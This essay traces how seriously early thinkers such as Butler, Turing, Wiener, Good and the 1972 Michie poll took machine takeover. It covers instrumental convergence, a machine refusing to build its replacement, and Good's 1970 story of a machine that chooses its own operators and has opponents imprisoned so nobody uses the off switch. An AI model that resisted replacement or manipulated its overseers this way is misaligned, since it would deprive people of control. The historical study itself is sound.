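# Was AI takeover taken seriously early on, and might it have been ignored altogether?

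## What would count as AI takeover being widely believed?

AI takeover is the idea that artificial intelligence might gain lasting control over human affairs, against human wishes or without anyone's agreement. The idea is older than AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of AI risks for policymakers, lists Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, three founding figures of computing, among those who worried early about losing control of machines. Decades later, some founders of today's leading AI companies spoke publicly about the same danger.

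These facts leave open how widely and firmly people believed in AI takeover before AI systems became powerful, and whether engineers might have built the same technology without ever acknowledging that it could escape human control. Neither question has a clear answer until we specify what believing in takeover means, because a person can believe in it in several quite different senses.

### The terms

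A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Older texts call this an "ultraintelligent machine", a phrase from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who was chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) gave a short argument that people still use to introduce the subject. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could design a machine better than itself, which could then do the same. Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion". Someone can expect an explosion without expecting takeover, because the machines might stay obedient, and can also fear takeover by machines that improve slowly.

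Takeover is also narrower than "loss of control", the term now common in policy documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that their own control weakens. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts both under one heading. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) extends the term further, to cases where humans lose control and no AI gains it. The difference matters when reading old texts. A writer in 1960 who feared that managers would defer too readily to computers was worried about loss of control, but not about takeover unless the fear was that the computers would end up in control.

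The usual reason for expecting a very capable machine to seek control is that control would help it achieve its goals, not that it would be malicious. Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, based this argument on two claims. The first is that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent machine might have almost any aim. The second, which he called instrumental convergence, is that certain intermediate steps, such as surviving and acquiring resources, help whatever the aim. Human control stands in the way of those steps, so machines with aims unlike ours might prefer a world in which they are fully in charge, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts it.

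Philosophers still dispute the claim that AIs are likely to seek power because it would be useful to them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would serve many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. An argument for takeover has to show that machines would want power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it, and Thorstad thinks the leading arguments fall short. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim but doubts that it predicts much, except for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Whoever is right, a history of the belief has to distinguish researchers who considered such an argument and rejected it from those who never encountered one.

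### Four degrees of seriousness

"Taking takeover seriously" can mean any of the following, in rising order of commitment:

- having heard of it;
- thinking it possible;
- thinking it likely enough to matter;
- acting on it at some cost, whether in money, time, reputation or a delayed product.

A person can think AI takeover is "likely enough to matter" without thinking it is more likely than not. Bostrom (2014) argued in *Superintelligence* that an intelligence explosion would deserve the utmost seriousness even at a moderately small probability, because so much is at stake. Someone who puts the chance of takeover at 5% may well believe it is likely enough to matter.

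Imagine a computer scientist in 1968. She has read Good's paper. Over dinner she argues that machines will overtake people within her lifetime, and when a friend presses her she puts the chance that they end up in charge at one in five. She repeats the figure to a reporter, who prints it. On Monday she goes back to her theorem-proving program. She moves no student onto the question, spends none of her grant on it, and would not dream of slowing down. She scores as high as anyone could on having heard of takeover, and zero on acting on it. Her remark to the reporter is lip service: public acknowledgement of a risk with no costly action to match it. (Bostrom's charge against the real researchers of that period is harsher, namely that they did not offer even this much.)

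Her inaction is hard to interpret, though. She may think there are forty years to spare, see nothing useful to do yet, or not have meant "one in five" seriously when she said it at dinner. Real cases are ambiguous in the same way. *Diary of a Doomer*, an AI researcher's memoir, describes how Yoshua Bengio, a leading figure in deep learning, moved in the 2010s from treating the worry as nonsense to calling it valid, worth a few people's attention, and less pressing than other problems. He sincerely changed his mind about whether takeover is possible, but his new view gave almost no one a reason to act.

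*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, and 42% that artificial general intelligence (which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists) is too far away to be worth worrying about. If everyone answered every question, at least one expert in five must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the danger is overstated. 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, the argument behind the concern, or had heard only the name. Field emailed 1,090 people and about one in ten replied, so the percentages are a poor guide to the whole profession. Even so, the overlap shows that people can readily approve of concern without holding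 the belief that would justify it.

To say that people widely believed in AI takeover, one would want to find many who thought it likely enough to matter, and at least some who gave something up because they thought so. The question of whether developers might have ignored it altogether has a much lower threshold, since one sentence of lip service in a company's founding documents would count as acknowledgement.

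### Whose belief, and how early

What counts as "widely believed" depends on whether the group is AI researchers, company founders, commentators (such as journalists, novelists and philosophers) or the general public, because these groups differ enormously in size. Ten scientists attended the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that people often take as the start of the field. The founders of the leading companies are a similarly small group, and two or three convinced founders can set a firm's stated purpose. That many believers among the general public would not show that the belief is widespread.

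The meaning of "early" also depends on the group. For the research field, it means the 1950s to the 1970s, when the pioneers set its aims and habits. For today's companies, it means roughly 2009 to 2015, the years leading up to the founding of DeepMind in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015. A remark from 1965 can show what those founders could have read, but not what they thought of it. Commentators and the public have no founding date, so the useful cutoff for them is 2014, when *Superintelligence* came out and warnings from famous people began to appear often in the news.

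How to interpret a researcher's silence also depends on the date. Bostrom notes that since the 1940s, forecasters have often expected human-level machines in about twenty years. A pioneer who expected them by 1980 and never asked what would follow had overlooked the consequences of something he expected during his own career. By 1990, funding and confidence in the field had collapsed twice, and a researcher who kept quiet then could reasonably say that the matter was remote.

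### What each kind of evidence can show

Published papers and books are the easiest evidence to find. They show that somebody had the idea and was willing to put their name to it. But they over-represent people who could risk some of their reputation and people with something new to say, since papers that only agree with an earlier warning rarely get published.

Private papers come closer to what a person really thought, and sometimes they contradict what that person published. Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. James Barrat had counted him among the optimists until Good's former assistant gave him a short autobiography that Good had written in 1998 for an award and never read aloud. Barrat describes it in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book on AI risk.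 Writing in the third person, Good suspected that the word "survival" should now be "extinction", and thought that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Such papers are found by luck, and more often when the writer was famous. Other records remain private. Luke Muehlhauser compiled a timeline of early thinking in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), but he could not publish the first years of the extropians mailing list because subscribers had agreed to keep their discussions private. The list was a futurist forum launched in 1991, and its members worked out many of the later arguments.

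Polls are the only source that covers people who never wrote about the subject, but their results depend on who is asked and who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a median estimate of about 50% for AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. AI researchers answering a nearly identical question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Changes in wording and two years of AI progress may explain part of the gap, but the audience had also chosen to attend an event on this topic. The researchers' average was 16.2%, more than three times their median, because a minority gave high numbers, so a writer can make the same survey look calm or alarming by choosing which figure to report. Polls of specialists also depend on who responds. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), Müller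 and Bostrom combined answers from separate groups, including senior technical researchers and participants at a philosophy conference, many of whom doubted large claims about AI. The groups responded at different rates, so the pooled result partly reflects who replied.

A probability given in a survey may not reflect a real belief. In *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a forum discussion, one participant found researchers' public manner very inconsistent with a survey in which half of them gave at least a 10% chance of existential catastrophe. Another replied that the probabilities probably meant very little, since people will give a figure when asked for one. The researchers may have held the belief and failed to act on it, or they may never have really held it. The survey alone cannot settle which, and the best check is whether respondents had spent any time thinking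 about the subject before being asked.

Press coverage shows which ideas readers had the chance to come across, but it is poor evidence that they believed them. Editors prefer striking stories to typical ones, so they can run many headlines about killer robots even when few readers believe in AI takeover.

Conduct is the best evidence of the highest degree of seriousness, because sacrifices are harder to fake than opinions. But motives can be mixed, since a founder who warns about his own product may also attract recruits, investors and attention. In a discussion of *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, one writer guessed that Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, meant his warnings in 2015, but took a later interview as a sign that he was dropping them once that suited him. Both are guesses about what Altman was thinking, and a record of what he gave up, and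 when, would be better evidence.

None of these sources directly shows whether developers might have ignored the risk altogether, because nobody can survey people in a history that didn't happen. Manheim imagined AI's history without its early advocates in *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, but added that "none of this is evidence". Answering the question requires a causal argument about who got the idea from whom and who would probably have reached it alone.

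### The problem of selected quotations

In 2020 someone asked on the forum LessWrong, in *Did AI pioneers not worry much about AI risks?*, why the AI pioneers of the 1940s to 1980s seemed to care so little about the risk. The replies were mostly counterexamples. One commenter named Turing, Good, Wiener and the American AI researcher Marvin Minsky, but was unsure whether they had gone beyond "one speech or whatever". The same commenter cited a book by Wiener but admitted to not having read it. Another posted passages by Turing and Good copied from a blog. These replies showed that a few pioneers had mentioned the risk, but not how much they cared about it.

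Accurate quotations from Good can suggest three different attitudes to takeover, depending on how much they include. The version in the thread ends with the statement that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, which reads as a forecast of plenty. Good's sentence goes on to attach a condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control," which turns the passage into a warning. Adding the paper's opening line about survival makes it part of a plea to build the machine quickly. Barrat remarks that writers often drop both the condition and the opening line.

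Longer lists have the same weakness. Muehlhauser's timeline has thirteen dated entries for the 130 years from 1863 to 1993. Three of them are Good's, and four rest at least partly on fiction. Muehlhauser included only new ideas, which suits a history of ideas but doesn't show how many people believed them. If a thousand engineers had agreed with Good in 1966, or dismissed him, the timeline would be the same. One reader complained that it was "a cherry picked set" that left out the many qualified sceptics. Muehlhauser asked who had criticised these ideas before 1993. The reader answered that nobody argues against an idea until others start to promote it, and a third participant pointed out that Muehlhauser could add sceptics only if they had written something. There may have been no early critics to list, most likely because few people had met the idea or thought it worth rebutting, so the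 lack of critics doesn't show that people agreed with it.

Hindsight makes the selection of quotations more biased. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that the danger of an intelligence explosion "may seem obvious now", and a reader who finds it obvious will pick out the one paragraph that anticipates it in a book about something else. Showing that many people held the idea requires knowing how many researchers, papers or newspaper readers there were in total, and so how many passed it by. A poll or count made at the time is better evidence than any quotation. Without one, quotations can only establish a minimum number of people who held the idea, which for the 1950s and 1960s is a handful.

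## Who first warned that machines might take control, and did they mean it?

### Butler's letter of 1863

The earliest clear statement that machines might come to rule people is *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter printed in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863. Samuel Butler, a 27-year-old Englishman who later became a well-known novelist, signed it "Cellarius". Charles Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* less than four years earlier.

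Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life beside the plants and animals. They had developed from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, far faster than any animal had changed. People kept and improved the useful ones, so human use did for machines what natural selection did for animals, without machines having to want anything. People were also giving them "self-regulating, self-acting power", which Butler expected to serve machines as intellect serves us. He concluded that, over the ages, we would find ourselves the inferior race.

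Butler expected machines to gain control through human dependence rather than violence, as more people each day spent their lives tending them. Machines would still need people to build, feed and repair them, so they would treat us about as kindly as we treat horses and dogs. In today's terms this is closer to passive loss of control than to a revolt, although it ends with machines holding "the real supremacy over the world". Butler then called on his readers to destroy every machine at once, adding that if this was impossible, it proved that our servitude had already begun.

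Parts of the letter are plainly comic. Butler imagined a "fertile union between two steam engines" and presented the whole subject, free of charge, to the Philosophical Society. Nobody could have carried out his proposal, and he did not try. But the steps in his argument are hard to fault, and he kept developing them. In *Butler And Mesopotamia*, a letter to the same newspaper, Primrose (1960) mentions a second article that followed soon after the first, though Butler kept no copy. He later expanded the idea into three chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872). When The Press reprinted Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* in 1935, it called the letter the most notable of his contributions. By then the idea had been in print for seventy years, mostly as literature. Its later importance comes from Turing and Wiener, two scientists who cited Butler when they took it up.

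### Von Neumann's threshold

Butler's machines could not reproduce without people. He accepted that this might change one day, in a way "which we are hardly yet able to conceive". In the late 1940s John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped design the first modern computers, began to work out how machines could reproduce on their own.

Muehlhauser's timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes von Neumann twice. In 1948 he observed that a machine that makes other machines will normally make simpler ones, much as a lathe is more complicated than the bolts it makes. He thought this was true only below a certain level of complexity, above which automata could copy themselves or even build "higher entities". In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, he added that the process could become "explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex and more capable than itself.

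Neither passage is a warning. Von Neumann did not mention human control in them, and a more complex automaton is not necessarily more intelligent. He did give a reason to think that a chain of machines, each better than the one before, was possible. Good needed this premise ten years later. On this evidence, von Neumann belongs in a history of the intelligence explosion, but not among those who feared takeover.

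### Turing's two talks

Turing gave two BBC radio talks around 1951, and later writers have tended to quote them as one. The BBC broadcast *Can Digital Computers Think?* on 15 May 1951 and repeated it on 3 July. It was the second lecture in a series by British computing experts on the Third Programme, an evening service for listeners with serious tastes. Turing mainly wanted to defend describing computers as brains, and he raised the danger from machines only near the end.

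Turing reasoned that if a machine can think, it might think better than we do, "and then where should we be?" Even if we kept such machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, he thought we would feel greatly humbled as a species. He noted that the pig or the rat could in theory supersede us too, but that nobody worries about this because we assume it would take millions of years. He thought the danger from machines was "much closer". If it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, which made it "remote but not astronomically remote".

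The other talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, was for *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme made in Manchester in which a guest spoke each week and a panel responded. The regulars included the philosopher Michael Polanyi and two mathematicians who had worked with Turing on wartime code-breaking, Max Newman and Peter Hilton. Turing asked his listeners to assume, for the sake of argument, that intelligent machines were possible. He said intellectuals would oppose them for fear of losing their jobs, though there would be plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. Once machine thinking had started, it would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that sooner or later people would have to "expect the machines to take control", much as Butler had described in *Erewhon*.

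Muehlhauser's timeline treats that last remark as a forecast. Diane Proudfoot and Jack Copeland, philosophers who have written extensively about Turing, are less willing to take it at face value. In *Mocking AI Panic* (2015), Proudfoot read Turing as gently mocking people who feared runaway machines, though she allowed that his humour had a serious edge. Copeland once called the vision "comic-strip stuff", which criticises its quality more than it questions whether Turing believed it. *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence*, an Oxford University Press blog article, takes the ironic reading furthest, presenting Turing as a satirist of both alarmists and utopians.

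Turing may not have meant his warning seriously. He could have been mocking alarmists, since newspapers of the late 1940s had warned that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control". He also liked to joke in public, and told the press that a machine's sonnet would be better appreciated by another machine. *Erewhon*, which he mentioned, is a satire, so the reference may have been a hint to his listeners that he was joking.

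The wording of the talks supports the irony reading less well. According to Oxford University Press, Turing signalled that he was being ironic by citing *Erewhon*, and then "added" his line about the pig and the rat. But he cited *Erewhon* in the Manchester talk and spoke of the pig and the rat on a different programme, the May lecture, where he never mentioned Butler. *Mocking AI Panic* also joins the two talks, combining the May lecture's thousand-year estimate with the Manchester talk's prediction that machines would take control, though neither talk contained both.

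Turing's dates also don't fit a parody. Someone mocking alarmists would probably exaggerate how near the danger was. Turing said that machines would soon overtake us *once* they had begun to think, and he put the danger itself within a thousand years. The blog article drops that condition and says he mockingly suggested that superhuman AI "would soon emerge". It also quotes him as calling the prospect "remote" but leaves out the rest of the phrase.

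Turing's May lecture contains one stronger piece of evidence for irony. He introduced the passage as a discussion of "irrational arguments", by which he meant that people oppose thinking machines because they dislike the idea. So "where should we be?" could be his imitation of a frightened listener. But he then gave his own opinion, that the danger was closer than the one from pigs and was "certainly something which can give us anxiety". He added that speakers on the subject usually offer some comfort by naming a human quality that no machine could ever imitate. He declined to offer any, although this would have been a natural point to dismiss the fear if he thought it was silly.

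The reference to Butler can also be read as part of the argument. Turing gave reasons why machines would become cleverer than us, but not why cleverer machines would end up in charge. On this reading, the phrase "in the way that is mentioned" in *Erewhon* supplies the missing reason, which is Butler's account of our growing dependence on machines. The idea was not a passing joke, as Turing had already written in a 1948 report that it was indisputable, in theory, that another species might supersede us.

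He probably meant the forecast and enjoyed the discomfort it caused. Denis Williams, a mathematician who knew him at Cambridge, recalled that he often mixed joking with seriousness. His jokes were mostly aimed at human vanity, especially that of intellectuals, and the harm he named in the May lecture was humiliation rather than death. He proposed no precaution beyond the passing remark about the power supply, and he closed by recommending the attempt to build a thinking machine because it would help us learn how we think. That puts him at the second of the four degrees, thinking takeover possible, and perhaps at the third. His mother remembered general agreement that he had put his case very clearly, but the case he was making was that computers could think, not that they might take control.

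### Wiener on badly stated purposes

Norbert Wiener gave his warning to fellow scientists. He was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He lectured to a committee on science and human welfare at the Chicago meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science on 27 December 1959, and *Science* published the text the following May. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) began with a view he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, so they can always step in and change what it does. He complained that many people had used this view to dismiss Butler's prediction.

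Wiener's counterexample was a checkers program developed at IBM. A simple game-playing program scores each possible move using fixed weights for factors such as pieces gained and mobility. A learning program also periodically analyzes past games and changes its weights to match those that led to wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this, the checkers program could beat the man who had written it.

Speed made this dangerous. Wiener accepted that people might eventually be able to understand anything a machine did, but the machine might finish its task long before then. An off switch would not help an operator who did not know when to press it. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. He also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner could go bankrupt from making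 unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

The bottle factory does exactly what its owner asked. Wiener found the same pattern in old stories about magic, such as "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. His most serious case was nuclear war, where he thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day control the button. They would have to learn from war games, because enough real wars to train them would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points even though the country did not survive. Wiener concluded that when we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, we must first make certain that the purpose we give it is what we really want, and not just "a colorful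 imitation" of it.

Almost none of this requires takeover, since the bottle factory does not end up ruling anyone. Wiener argued separately, in a short passage on slavery, that machines might take over. A slaveholder wants his slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Wiener thought clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their duller Roman masters, and he wrote that Butler's catastrophe came nearer as machines operated at a higher level.

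Wiener was almost certainly serious. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) quotes his 1956 autobiography, where he described deciding to move from the greatest secrecy to "the greatest publicity" about the dangers of the new developments. In 1949 he wrote an essay on the machine age for *The New York Times*. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* recounts that the editor rejected two drafts and asked Wiener to combine them, and he gave up. In the surviving draft, part of which Vice later printed, he warned that every degree of independence we give a machine is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". He returned to the subject after 1960 in his book *God & Golem, Inc.* He did more to spread the idea of machine takeover than anyone else who raised it in these years, although he also worried about unemployment and war.

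Newspapers covered Wiener's 1959 lecture. According to Freethink, reporters described him as a new and better-educated Butler. The reply to the lecture also made headlines, including "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat To Taking Over Man's World".

### Samuel's reply

The IBM expert was Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program that Wiener used as his evidence. *Science* printed his reply on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces its best-known passage, in which Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary ones that it derives from them by rules the programmer also specified. Samuel thought that anyone who believed otherwise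 must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion too.

This is a good answer to the passage on slavery. A Greek slave had wishes of his own before anyone gave him orders, and greater intelligence helped him get what he already wanted. Wiener gave no reason to think that a checkers program would develop such wishes by getting better at checkers.

But Samuel's reply does not address the bottle factory example. There, the machine follows the programmer's intentions "as specified in advance", and the trouble arises because the specification differs from what he wanted. This can happen even if, as Samuel says, the machine has no will. His reply also does not address speed. Even if everything the machine does originates with the programmer, he may find out too late what he has told it to do.

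Turing had answered a similar objection nine years earlier, in his May lecture. He agreed that a machine can do only what we order it to do, but said that we may give the orders without knowing their consequences, just as someone can plant a seed without understanding how it germinates. Samuel's own program fits this description. He gave it a rule for adjusting its weights, and playing produced the weights with which it later beat him.

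Samuel seems not to have noticed how much he conceded with his phrase about subsidiary intentions. If a machine can derive new aims from the ones we give it, the important question is which aims it will derive. Bostrom's 2012 argument supports Samuel in one respect, because a clever machine need not resent its master if intelligence and goals vary independently. But it also supports Wiener, because under instrumental convergence the machine might still resist us while pursuing aims that it derived entirely from our instructions. Neither man made that argument in 1960, although between them they had most of the ideas behind it.

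Samuel never changed his mind. Samuel (1981), commenting on an older paper by Wiener, complained that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He preferred Wiener's view in 1952, that the dangers of machines were not those of an independent will, but "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel meant this as a rebuke to the later Wiener, but it also fits the bottle factory fairly well. He explained that Wiener had been calm in 1952 because he thought computers would always be far less complex than brains. Samuel reported that new chips had closed much of that gap by 1981, but he insisted that Wiener's earlier conclusion was still valid. At least one leading researcher, then, met the idea early, thought about it for two decades, and rejected it.

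### Good's changes of mind

Good is the only one of these writers whose published views on the intelligence explosion can be followed from decade to decade. He set out the idea in a research report for IBM in June 1959, six months before Wiener's lecture. The argument was already complete in the passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes. Good wrote that people would no longer need to work after the explosion, and that the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings", but he did not say how to do it.

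Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good was far more cheerful. He described a series of steps, of which the hard one was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would then cost many times more, but one with the potential of a baby Newton would cost only slightly more than that. People could educate this last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978, whereas Turing had allowed a thousand years.

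In 1962 Good listed the dangers as overpopulation, unemployment, and a conflict between rival machines, and no longer mentioned extermination. To prevent such a conflict, he wanted a single machine under the control of the United Nations. If the Americans and the Russians each built one first, he supposed that the two machines would hold a summit and decide to merge, and he wrote "Oracles of the world unite!" He also noticed that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, an early version of the worry that machines will try to preserve themselves. But he saw this as an obstacle to progress, and proposed letting the machine improve itself instead. The essay appeared in *The Scientist Speculates*, a collection of what Good, its editor, called partly baked ideas, so it's hard to know how much of it he would have defended.

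In 1965 Good raised the danger again by adding the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to control it. This condition is odd, because the machine's instructions are only worth having if it is already on our side, and Good left that problem open.

By 1970 Good had begun to work on the problem. In a paper on the social effects of computers, which *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes at length, he responded to the suggestion that people could simply switch off the power. He told a story in which a machine recommends who should operate it and that they be well paid. It chooses older men who do not fear for their jobs, and later replaces them with robots. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. It never needs to use force against the person at the switch, because it has already chosen that person. Good concluded that people would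 have to watch the machine's motivation, as they should with politicians. Turing had mentioned the power switch in 1951 without asking whether it would work.

Good raised the matter because he thought the effects would be enormous, "good or bad", even if the chance of such a machine arriving soon was small. This is a clear early statement of the third degree of seriousness, that takeover is likely enough to matter. He hoped for a thorough discussion of the safeguards by 1980, and to that end he wrote that "an association for considering it should be started". But he was not simply an alarmist. He reasoned that if machines replaced us and were not conscious, their world would have zero value, which was better than many human societies in which most people had lived in misery.

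Nobody seems to have taken up Good's call. A poll of AI researchers in 1972 and a meeting at the Villa Serbelloni in Italy touched on the subject, but neither was a standing association, and there is no sign that Good founded one himself. His ideas did find a few readers. In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz repeated, almost word for word, Good's claim that human survival might depend on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He added that the machine might instead take over and make people redundant. But he thought a "merely intelligent man" could hardly predict what such a machine would do, which is a reason to speculate about it rather than to set up a committee. In 1982, two years after his own deadline, Good observed that philosophers were nowhere near settling what an ethical machine should value, and he did not rule out building the ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it.

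## What did the first generation of AI researchers think of the risk?

In the first chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that the pioneers of AI expected human-level machines soon but mostly never asked what would come next, as if their "speculation muscle" had exhausted itself on the way there. He also wrote that they "gave no lip service—let alone serious thought—to any safety concern" about artificial minds and potential computer overlords, which he found astonishing even for an era that was not good at judging new technologies. He qualified these criticisms with "mostly" and "for the most part", and an endnote lists exceptions: Wiener, Good, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin and, by 1984, Marvin Minsky.

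The field's founding document fits the charges well. In 1955 John McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues from industry asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for the Dartmouth workshop. Their aims included finding out how to make machines "improve themselves", which Good later expected to become a runaway process. They thought a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself and that the subject deserved study, but they did not mention any danger. People asking for money rarely explain how their success might do harm, though, so the omission is weak evidence of what they believed. Better evidence comes from 1972, when a colleague asked AI researchers the question directly and McCarthy answered at length.

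### A poll of 67 computer scientists

The colleague was Donald Michie, a friend of Good's from wartime code-breaking who directed machine intelligence research at the University of Edinburgh. Michie (1973) reported in his *Nature* article *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* on a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. One question was about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered it called the risk negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

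If Bostrom were right about the whole field, nearly everyone should have called the risk negligible or left the question blank. Michie did not say how many answered, so some may well have left it blank. More than thirty computer scientists thought the risk was at least substantial if all 67 answered, or about ten if only twenty answered.

The poll has other weaknesses. Michie did not explain how he chose the 67, and he knew many people in a small field, so he may have picked people who shared his interests. He did not define takeover, so one respondent may have pictured a robot revolt and another the slow dependence that Butler described. "Ultimate" could mean in fifty years or in a thousand. The reported answers included nothing between "negligible" and "substantial", so somebody who put the risk at 3% had to round it up or down. Michie also came up with the question himself, so the poll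 tells us little about whether the respondents had ever asked it.

Powell's archival study, *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (2023), found that Michie had already given the same questionnaire to participants at a conference in June 1972. It asked them when they expected human-level machines, on a scale from five to fifty years, and whether intellectual and cultural life would be enhanced, unaffected or left to atrophy. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, had expressed doubt in its summary, *Michie Survey*, about whether Michie ran the poll himself. Powell's finding probably settles that doubt.

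According to AI Impacts, the replies about timing were roughly divided between twenty years, fifty years and more than fifty years. Many respondents who saw a substantial risk must therefore have thought it was at least a generation away, which helps to explain why they did so little. Most respondents also expected machine intelligence to enrich human culture, so some probably believed in both a great benefit and a substantial risk of takeover.

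Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, appear to have printed Michie's data in a table. They also ran their own Delphi study, in which experts answer questions in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others' responses. They asked when various AI products would reach the market, and whether the products' applications and effects were possible and desirable. Powell quotes the paper's "strong mood of optimism". Someone who knew the field only through questions about products could easily have missed the unease that Michie's question revealed.

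### The meeting at Villa Serbelloni

The conference was Michie's idea. He began discussing it with the Rockefeller Foundation in August 1970 and originally called it "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker". It took place from 11 to 15 June 1972 at Villa Serbelloni, the foundation's conference centre on Lake Como in Italy. By then its title was "The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research". Powell reads the change as a shift from the researchers' own duties to the effects of their work.

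The ten men who took part were Michie, McCarthy, Cordell Green of Stanford, Peter Landin of Queen Mary College in London, Alan Robinson of Syracuse University, Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor of Xerox, Peter Will of IBM, Takayasu Ito of Mitsubishi Electric, and Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a banker whom Michie invited as a "lay assessor". The villa's director thought the group badly needed "social anthropologists, political scientists, and philosophers". Michie's wife Jean, a psychologist, came too. Michie insisted that she was a genuine member of the conference, but the director counted her among the wives, and Green's outline of the discussion does not mention her.

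Powell found McCarthy listed in the foundation's papers as an expert speaker and says that he attended. The story that he stayed away comes from Margaret Boden, a philosopher who has written histories of AI. She wrote in a 2016 book that McCarthy refused to join the others because it was too soon to speculate. The mistake may have grown out of his doubts beforehand, since he warned Michie that "We may just waste each other's time." Powell still uses Boden's phrase "too early to speculate" for McCarthy's view, but it comes from the same passage as the error, so McCarthy's own letters are a safer guide to what he thought.

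Michie chose the group's background reading. It included Good's 1965 paper, which set out the argument for an intelligence explosion, and an essay by Joseph Weizenbaum, a critic of computing from within the field. It did not include Wiener's lecture. Michie also relied on a paper by Richard Gregory, an experimental psychologist who had worked with him at Edinburgh. Gregory warned that important effects often come from causes nobody notices. His example was the horse-drawn bus, which led to poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, and so to illness.

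Green's outline lists the risks that the group discussed:

- people losing freedom as machines take over decisions;
- people losing control because they cannot understand complex systems;
- automated networks that run cities and disregard human values;
- computer aids for "political megalomaniacs";
- democratic governments using computers to watch, persuade and coerce their citizens;
- "cut-throat" international competition in machine intelligence.

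Few of these dangers amount to AI takeover. The dangers from megalomaniacs and governments involve people misusing machines, and the loss of understanding is what policy documents now call passive loss of control. City networks that disregard human values come closest. Michie described them in *Nature* as autonomous systems for electricity, traffic, police, banking, schools and hospitals. Residents might come to depend on these systems when nobody could fully understand or control them any longer. That is a likelier danger than a robot revolt, and closer to Butler's concerns than to Good's. Takeover itself came up in Michie's questionnaire, which he handed out on the first day and again on the last.

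The group also suggested remedies. Michie listed auditing procedures for computer programs, research on programs that could understand other programs, and programs that would teach people how to use intelligent systems. According to Powell, Green's notes on megalomaniacs also mentioned state control of access to large databases. Powell observes that the remedies were mostly technical. The group acknowledged that governments might have a role in limiting machine intelligence projects, but she found that the participants largely refused to consider whether the risks should limit their research. The group listed the possibility of people and intelligent machines merging into "mixed societies" as something that might be good or bad, separate from the risks and benefits.

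The participants then signed a cautious joint conclusion. They acknowledged a wide range of "increasingly important social consequences" from computing and automation, but maintained that machine intelligence needed more time to develop. The conclusion did not commit anyone to further work.

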